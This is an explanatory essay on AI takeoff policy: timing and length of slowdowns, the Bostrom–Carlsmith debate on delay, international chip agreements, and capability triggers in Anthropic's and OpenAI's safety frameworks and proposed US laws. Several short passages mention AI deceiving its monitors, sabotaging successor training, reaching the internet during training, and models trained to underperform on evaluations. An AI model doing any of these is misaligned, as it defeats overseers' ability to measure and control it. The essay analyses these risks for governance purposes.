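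The third option would let companies use AI for AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. When task length doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If the newest models can complete 16-hour tasks, researchers would be limited to models that can complete tasks of about 3.4 hours. If task length instead doubled every two months, that limit would fall to about 42 minutes. The rule therefore restricts companies much more when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to restrict companies very little.

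According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the age rule allows faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It also delays the point at which AI could sabotage the training of its successor. The public would probably get new models before researchers could use them to build the next ones. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

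The AI Futures Project still thinks both the age rule and the fixed shares place too much of the time early. It would prefer a well-run limit on each company's risk, which would slow companies most when the danger was greatest.

### Time early or time late

Extra time is more valuable late in a takeoff, when AI systems are more dangerous to rush and can do more of the safety and governance work. The main reason to want some of that time earlier is theft. If a company can't protect its models, thieves and copiers gain more as the models become more capable. A government might slow progress at a lower capability level while companies improve their security. The AI Futures Project suggests that this could even give the United States a larger lead over China at superhuman levels, because the later models would be harder for China to steal.

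Governments that wait for the right moment to slow AI may also miss it. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. But by the time people agree that AI has reached this milestone, it may have reached more dangerous ones, and a government that promised to act might change its mind. If agreement takes six months of an 18-month takeoff, a third of the takeoff will have passed before the delay begins.

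Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive slowing would clearly help already, while others expect it to be neutral or slightly good. They all want to start a moderate version immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%, so that officials can learn how to run it.

A company relying on its own lead must also choose when to pause. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* argues that pausing when the next systems might be too capable to control is probably too early. Continuing past that point, despite some risk of losing control, would leave more of the lead for work on handing tasks over to AI safely. This reasoning depends on how short the lead is. A company with only a three-month lead may reasonably save it for the handover, but a company that expects its controls to fail before then might never get to use its lead.

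Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the preference for late delay further. He expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the real system. He divides the time that follows into weeks to months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and then very slow progress indefinitely. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would and then pause briefly before using it widely.

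His advice assumes that somebody will be able to pause on reaching AGI. If several companies got there within weeks of one another, and none could wait without being overtaken, they would have rushed to AGI and then been unable to slow down. Speeding up before AGI also leaves less time to learn about problems from weaker systems. The plan suits a developer with a secure lead or a binding agreement much better than a group of close competitors.

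### How long a delay is worth its cost

Bostrom's broader argument is that delay kills people too, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that they would live for about 1,400 more if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people now alive a longer life expectancy than never launching it as long as

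(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while safety improves. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would lower it to 18%. Someone alive today would have an 80% chance of surviving a launch now. If the launch came a year later, they would have to survive both the year and the launch. Bostrom puts the annual risk of death at 2.5%, based on an average of 40 years left to live, so their chance would be 0.975 × 0.82, or about 80%. On this estimate, waiting a year would not improve their chance of survival.

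Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. At that rate, the chance of surviving both a year's delay and the launch is 0.9925 × 0.82, or 81.4%, so the delay is worthwhile. The calculation favours delay even more for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year, so humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.999 × 0.82, or 81.9%.

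In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast safety progress favours launching earlier because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. But if the risk is very high and hardly falls at all, the best choice in these models is never to launch. The best date also differs between people, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

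Bostrom considers only people already alive and says that an analysis focused on existential risk would need to include other factors. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore them when the whole human future is at risk. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years and possibly much longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom classes Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This classification fits Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI but overlooks his advice to pause once AGI exists.

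Carlsmith also criticises some advocates of delay, who sometimes say it would be worthwhile even if the risk from misaligned AI were 1% or less, without asking how fast the risk is falling. If a year's work cut a 1% risk by a tenth, the gain of 0.1 percentage points would only match the other existential risks people face in that year. He makes a similar point about demands for formal proof of safety before development resumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similarly open-ended halt, a worldwide moratorium until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without catastrophic risk. This standard makes sense to someone who thinks that the risk is very high and other dangers are small. On Carlsmith's view, the required confidence should fall if waiting becomes more dangerous, for example because weaker AI has made biological weapons easier to produce.

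How much delay people need also depends on how they would use it. Carlsmith mainly wants AI systems to do alignment research, which could make a few years very productive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use a delay to make human researchers more intelligent and then have them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, because scientists would first have to develop the techniques and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Greenblatt's Plan B would not allow enough time for this approach.

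Decision-makers don't have to fix the length of a delay in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, the developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. These tests would quickly expose a very dangerous system but would barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, while systems with risks of 10% and 20% would do so 73% and 51% of the time. In this model, the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

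### A decade under an agreement

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a successful transition, describes the longest delay that anyone has worked out in detail. Its policy, like Greenblatt's, is called Plan A and relies on international cooperation. Scott Alexander explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote part of the scenario, so his account is sympathetic.

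In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could account for 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising it when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Alexander describes the pause as lasting about ten years, though in the scenario people begin to trust AI with some government powers around 2040. Most of the delay therefore comes when AI is at the level of top human experts.

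The AI Futures Project chose that level because people might still be able to contain such systems even if they were misaligned. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did while they carried out an enormous amount of alignment research. This wouldn't work for a superintelligence, which might find a way out. It also wouldn't work if top-expert systems could deceive both the AI systems monitoring them and the researchers relying on their results, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

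Plan A also limits how long the delay can last. Arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China or the United States might also secretly use the missing 1.5% of chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would keep improving too, until a university's computers could train a dangerous model and inspectors could no longer find every project. Alexander concludes that the countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

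Preparation has to start well before the agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. A government that started developing it only when it wanted to sign could lose as much time as Greenblatt's Plan B would gain.

### When delay backfires

A delay also gives rivals time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone. That is longer than the present American lead, which it estimates at four to eight months, because China would have no new American models to learn from. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The United States would therefore have about a year of delay at most, and any months it used before the dangerous stage would not be available during it.

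A wider agreement would have to deal with better algorithms as well as chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from five to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips, though AI systems doing AI research could have the opposite effect. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could hold for a few years and perhaps longer, but doubts they could hold for decades.

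Enforcing a delay may also concentrate power. This is less of a problem within one country, because a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft. But rival states would not trust the inspectors. To judge whether a new American system is safe, an international body would need to know how it works, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass on what they learned. The countries could share their algorithms, though the leader would then lose its advantage, or they could merge their work into one project. Alternatively, one coalition could become strong enough to impose the rules. Amodei proposed something similar in 2024, arguing that democracies should seek a clear military advantage through AI and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits. Carlsmith counts reliance on military dominance among his main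 worries about restraint, even when democracies dominate.

A delay does less harm if people can keep using existing AI. If 70% of computing power were reserved for customers, hospitals and businesses would lose only the gains from models that companies hadn't yet built. A ban on new data centres would do more harm, because it would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which create little risk.

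But computing power that serves customers today can train models tomorrow. If a company had been limited to using 5% of its chips for capability research and could use 50% as soon as the rule ended, it would immediately have ten times as much computing power for that research. The AI Futures Project worries more about this under an international agreement, which could last long enough for a huge stock of chips to build up. It proposes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten those chips if the agreement collapsed. A government could also avoid some of the jump by raising the limit in steps, as long as the agreement held. The more unused progress builds up, the easier it becomes for any one party to break through the ceiling and the more it gains by doing so.

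Bostrom adds several political risks. Work might move into secret military projects that the public could see less of. A temporary moratorium might become permanent, and people would never get AI's benefits. If a government paused too early and nothing happened, voters might conclude that the warnings had been false and refuse a later pause when it could do more good. This last risk is smaller for the pilot schemes that the AI Futures Project wants to start now, because they would slow companies only moderately.

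## Writing a measure into a rule: thresholds, triggers and who measures

A government that wants to slow AI development at a particular capability level needs a way to tell when companies have reached it. It can write a trigger into the rule, meaning a measurement or event that obliges someone to act, as companies do in their own safety policies. A measure that works well in a forecast can still make a poor trigger, because a forecaster can revise an estimate later, while an official has to act on the figure available at the time, and the companies facing restrictions have reasons to dispute it.

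A usable trigger should meet four conditions:

- People can observe it within days or weeks of its happening.
- It fires early enough to leave a positive margin, so that the response takes effect before the point of no return.
- A company can't avoid setting it off without also avoiding the danger.
- Someone other than the developer can check whether it has happened.

Few triggers meet all four criteria. A lethal accident is easy to confirm and hard to hide, but it comes late. Outsiders can check the size of a company's data centres, but size is only a rough guide to how dangerous the company's models are.

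Narrow triggers allow the fastest response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and if its monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Any connection is a failure of containment, so nobody has to debate what it means. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But OpenAI does the monitoring itself, and a model can become far more capable without reaching the internet.

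### How far below the danger to set the threshold

Testing a frontier model takes time, and AI keeps improving while the testers work. If an evaluation takes six weeks and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(1.5/4) = 1.30, or about 30%, before the result arrives. The threshold therefore has to be lower than the level that worries the regulator:

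threshold = dangerous level / 2^(total delay / doubling time)

The total delay also includes the time needed to respond and the time since the previous test, because a model may cross the threshold the day after a test. In the earlier example, people could still contain systems capable of tasks up to 512 hours long. The table shows where a regulator would have to set the threshold to have a measure in force by the time systems reach that limit.

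| Delays counted | Total delay | Threshold if task length doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week evaluation | 1.5 months | 395 hours | 304 hours |
| The same, with tests three months apart | 4.5 months | 235 hours | 108 hours |
| The same, with six months to pass a law | 10.5 months | 83 hours | 13 hours |

The best models had already passed 13 hours by the spring of 2026, so a government that expects two-month doublings and needs six months to legislate has no threshold left to wait for and has to pass the law in advance. The other five thresholds are all above 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable, and METR described even its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Until someone builds longer tests, a rule based on METR's time horizon would be triggered either immediately or at a point nobody could identify.

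Anthropic tried to build a safety buffer into its policy but has since given up. The 2023 version left a sixfold gap in effective compute between the models Anthropic tested and the level that would require stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish that gap and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush them. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The longer interval could still be the better choice if rushed tests miss abilities that careful ones would find, but then the threshold has to be lower to allow for the extra growth between rounds.

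A low threshold will also catch harmless systems. A rule can limit the harm from these false alarms by using two thresholds. The lower one requires a company to start testing and preparing, which is a small burden, and the higher one restricts what the company may do.

### Anthropic's doubling test

The most developed attempt to write takeoff speed into a rule is a company's own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that models can cross in either of two ways. They could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

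- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- Automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

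The baseline is harder to establish than the doubling. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Nobody can observe the first rate any longer, because every leading developer now uses AI in its research. The February version of the policy instead referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If progress in 2025 was, say, 1.5 times as fast for reasons other than AI, the present wording requires three times the old pace, whereas the February wording required twice. Anthropic regards the April edit to this language as clarifying that the test concerns the pace of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

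A further edit in July settled a case that readers had raised. If a shortage of chips halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. That is sensible in a rule about warning time, because a constant pace doesn't shorten anyone's time to respond. But automating research also creates a danger that people lose oversight of the work, which can happen at any speed. A company whose AI did 90% of the research at an unchanged pace would not cross the threshold under either version of the test.

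In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its indicators pointed to acceleration by a factor of less than two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, effective compute would then grow 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference that no existing measure of AI progress could detect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

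Anthropic made its next statements in filings with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and by its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a safety assessment saying it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

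Anthropic could make this determination only because its policy lets it act on what it expects. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a rule that relied on them would trigger late. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't pass on because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

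What a threshold triggers matters as much as how it is defined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy requires less. Anthropic now plans to log and analyse all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. A company is more likely to admit crossing a threshold if doing so commits it to little, but such a threshold also provides less safety. The filing may also have contributed to Anthropic's admission, because a company selling shares can be sued for concealing a risk it knows about.

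### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's policy does commit it to delaying development, but the conditions depend on its competitors. The commitment applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can, unless it stops believing that it has a "significant lead". Anthropic also commits to matching its competitors' precautions, or delaying until it does, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments.

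Neither commitment covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case most likely to tempt a company to keep going. Anthropic justifies this gap by arguing that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which the policy allows. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the change writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments but had let people believe it had bound itself to pause.

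As a trigger, the lead condition is hard to observe and check. The policy doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead. Anthropic can't see the models its rivals keep for internal use, and a lead measured in months responds slowly when one side accelerates. The estimate of the lead would therefore be least reliable when the commitment applied.

If three leading companies adopted the same rule and stayed within two months of one another, none of them would ever have to pause, even if all three would have accepted a joint delay. Current gaps are about that small. Yet Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company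 can therefore slow down without a trigger, but others can't rely on it to do so.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that needs no estimate of leads or acceleration. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research into more capable AI, though safety research is exempt. An auditor could check this from dated records, provided that staff can't pass off capability research as safety work. But if the evaluation takes six weeks, as in the earlier example, researchers could be using the model for four weeks before the results came in.

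### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement as either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. If several months means three, about three generations would go by before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted. Anthropic's test requires a smaller acceleration and allows a forecast, so it should be triggered much sooner.

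OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dates from 2023. A company that revises its thresholds as its models reach them may be correcting real mistakes, or it may be loosening them to avoid being bound by them. Outsiders need to compare the old and new texts to tell which.

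OpenAI has since looked for thresholds that several companies could share. In September it proposed common measures of progress towards self-improving AI and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not intend these standards to require licensing, testing before release or approval of models. National governments would decide whether to make the standards law.

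In the same proposal, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Seven weeks later Anthropic declared its own threshold met. Both statements can be true, because AI can double the pace of research while people still direct it. But an official who asked both companies whether AI had begun to improve itself could have received opposite answers, which is a good reason to agree on the threshold first.

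A later OpenAI post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), proposes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the level of the first limit or how to pass the check. If the companies applied the same limits consistently, each would know what its rivals had to do, information that Anthropic's lead condition lacks.

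### When the instruments disagree

A rule that refers to the pace of AI progress has to specify how to measure it, and current measures give different results. The Institute for Progress (IFP) contrasts Anthropic's own benchmarking, which suggests that its Mythos models started a new, faster trend, with Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Both could be right. Epoch scores models from the whole industry after their release, so one company could speed up for a while without changing the trend. Noise can also hide a speedup. An index might normally rise 15 points a year, with an error of about two points in each score and so nearly three in the difference between two scores. If the pace doubles, the index will be only about 3.8 points ahead of trend after three months, which could easily be chance. After six months it will be 7.5 points ahead,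 which is much harder to dismiss, but by then AI will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace while officials waited for the evidence.

Anthropic's automation index, the share of research that Claude leads, might move sooner, because research comes before the models it produces. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index doesn't meet the condition that someone else can check it. It also differs from the doubling test, since AI could lead half the research without doubling the pace of progress. A rule triggered by 50% automation could therefore take effect at quite a different time from one triggered by a doubled pace of progress.

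OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a common measure alongside other tests, and has published how its own scores changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure takes little compute to run and has no natural ceiling like the one METR has reached. But companies could lower their scores by training on the test passages, so an outside body would have to keep the passages secret. Perplexity may also miss much of what matters, because later training can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

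The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train their AI to do badly on tests of AI research to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

### What the laws require

American state laws don't yet use any of these measures. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Companies can also write one framework to comply with the law and another for their own use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan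 Calvin, a critic who complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, comes closest to a takeoff trigger. A company would have to report an internal model, before release, if it had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the bill puts no number on "materially", so a regulator who wanted to use it as a takeoff trigger would still need to say how much acceleration counts. A company could also argue that its researchers always prompt their models. IFP thinks the two bills would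 be effective at getting incident reports to the government.

### If-then thresholds

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to pace the arrival of more capable AI systems. IFP found the request too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version, in which companies would shift staff and computing power away from automated AI research if it crossed a threshold that marks severe risk. Some of these resources would go to spreading existing AI through the economy, and some to safety research or to defences such as better cybersecurity. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to start now on drafting the thresholds and the plan for shifting resources, with advice from companies and outside evaluators.

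Making the limit conditional could make agreement easier. As with the proposed rule on the age of models, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a strict limit because they expect it never to apply. This works only if the threshold is specific. A rule that applied when progress became "dangerously fast" would postpone the argument until the government had the least time for it.

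IFP gives several illustrations, which it doesn't offer as actual proposals:

- Pace: models improve from one version to the next by more than a set amount, on tests they haven't yet mastered.
- Cyberattack: an AI develops an efficient way to break a major encryption system such as RSA or AES.
- Biology: someone could use an AI to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum.
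- Misalignment: a company's internal tests cross a set level, or incidents cause more than a set amount of harm over a period.

Broken encryption is nearly impossible to dispute once somebody demonstrates it, but by then banks and governments would have no time to replace their systems. The pace threshold could be triggered earlier, but it has the measurement problems described above. For the biological threshold, testers would have to judge what a weapon would cost without making it. Harm from incidents is the easiest to verify, but only after it has happened, and the Hugging Face attack might not have reached a threshold expressed in money or lives.

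IFP prefers that companies voluntarily publish how far they have automated their research. It opposes legal mandates to disclose this and would reserve compulsory disclosure for risk management. This spares companies a heavy reporting burden and keeps some sensitive findings private, but a company approaching a threshold could stop publishing the figures that would show it. IFP's other proposals would partly address this by placing CAISI staff inside the companies and giving CAISI at least 184 employees and $84 million a year.

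### A cap on risk per month

The thresholds so far measure something thought to go with danger. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the danger itself by requiring each company to keep its existential risk below a set level every month. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would let a company choose how to comply. It could slow down, use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, or withdraw a model caught misbehaving.

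To illustrate the number, the project assumes that three companies are at the frontier and that assessors expect the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to take 18 months at full speed. In this example, the assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if the rule is in force and the United States still stays ahead of China. The project concludes that each company may incur roughly 1% risk a month on average.

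The result follows if the companies' risks are independent and spread evenly over the 18 months. Three companies for 18 months makes 54 company-months, and the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover has to be 60%. If *m* is the monthly risk for each company, then

(1 − *m*)^54 = 0.6

which gives *m* = 0.94%.

The calculation uses the length of takeoff at full speed, but the rule would slow companies down. If the slowdown added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% cap would allow a total risk of about 60%. To hold the total at 40%, the cap would have to fall to about 0.57%. A fourth company would also raise the total, to 52% over 18 months at the 1% cap. A regulator therefore has to recalculate the cap whenever the expected length of takeoff or the number of companies changes. It could instead fix the total and divide what remains among the companies, so that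 none could use up more risk by taking longer.

Risk will probably also vary over time. The project expects the early months to be safer and would set the maximum higher than the average. If each company incurred a 0.3% risk a month for the first year, it could incur about 2.2% a month for the last six months and keep the same total. The project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. The project also thinks companies might find 1% very hard to achieve, because training runs could produce models far more capable than expected.

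To apply the cap, the government would appoint several independent assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would determine whether the company has to act. The choice of assessors could easily change the outcome. If three assessors with equal weights put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is about 1.2% and the company has to act. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.35% and the company can carry on.

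Experience would do little to show who was right. If the true risk was 1% per company-month, there would be a 58% chance of all 54 months passing without a takeover. If it was 3%, the chance would still be 19%. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible. The project prefers early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, because governments may lose the power to intervene long before the deaths begin. Existing assessments, including METR's, don't put numbers on the risk.

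The project still considers a well-run cap the best of its options, but acknowledges that a badly run one could be worse than a cruder rule. Companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the judgement was biased, whereas a minimum share of computing power applies to everyone alike. The cap also gives companies little reason to pay for alignment research that would help only years later.

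### Who measures, and who can change the rule

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision on a risk report to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. If the case for continuing depends heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and again in July, four months before declaring it met, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic publishes and explains its revisions, but a law would not let a company change the threshold it is measured against.

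A law has the opposite weakness, because it is slow to change. Illinois took 16 months to adopt its act, and a definition that legislators wrote in 2025 would have missed most of the problems that Anthropic found with its own definition. A legislature could set the consequences of crossing a threshold and let an agency update the measurement, with a public record of every change. Lobbying could influence the agency, but less than a company's own interests influence the company.

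Outside review already exists, but the developer sets its terms. Anthropic requires it for significantly redacted reports on models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its conclusions. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every four months, it would have grown about 1.9-fold in that time.

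Amodei's November proposals would give outsiders more power. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. OpenAI's September standards avoid such approvals. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of asking for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to prevent it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require audits in states including Massachusetts.

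Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. This would shorten the largest delays in the threshold table, because an evaluator who could watch a training run wouldn't have to wait three months for the next scheduled test and could begin the six-week evaluation before the model was finished. If that removed the three months and half of the six weeks, the total delay in the table's last row would fall from 10.5 months to 6.75, and the threshold at four-month doublings would rise from 83 hours to 159. The regulator could then let companies build models almost twice as capable, by that measure, before it had to intervene.
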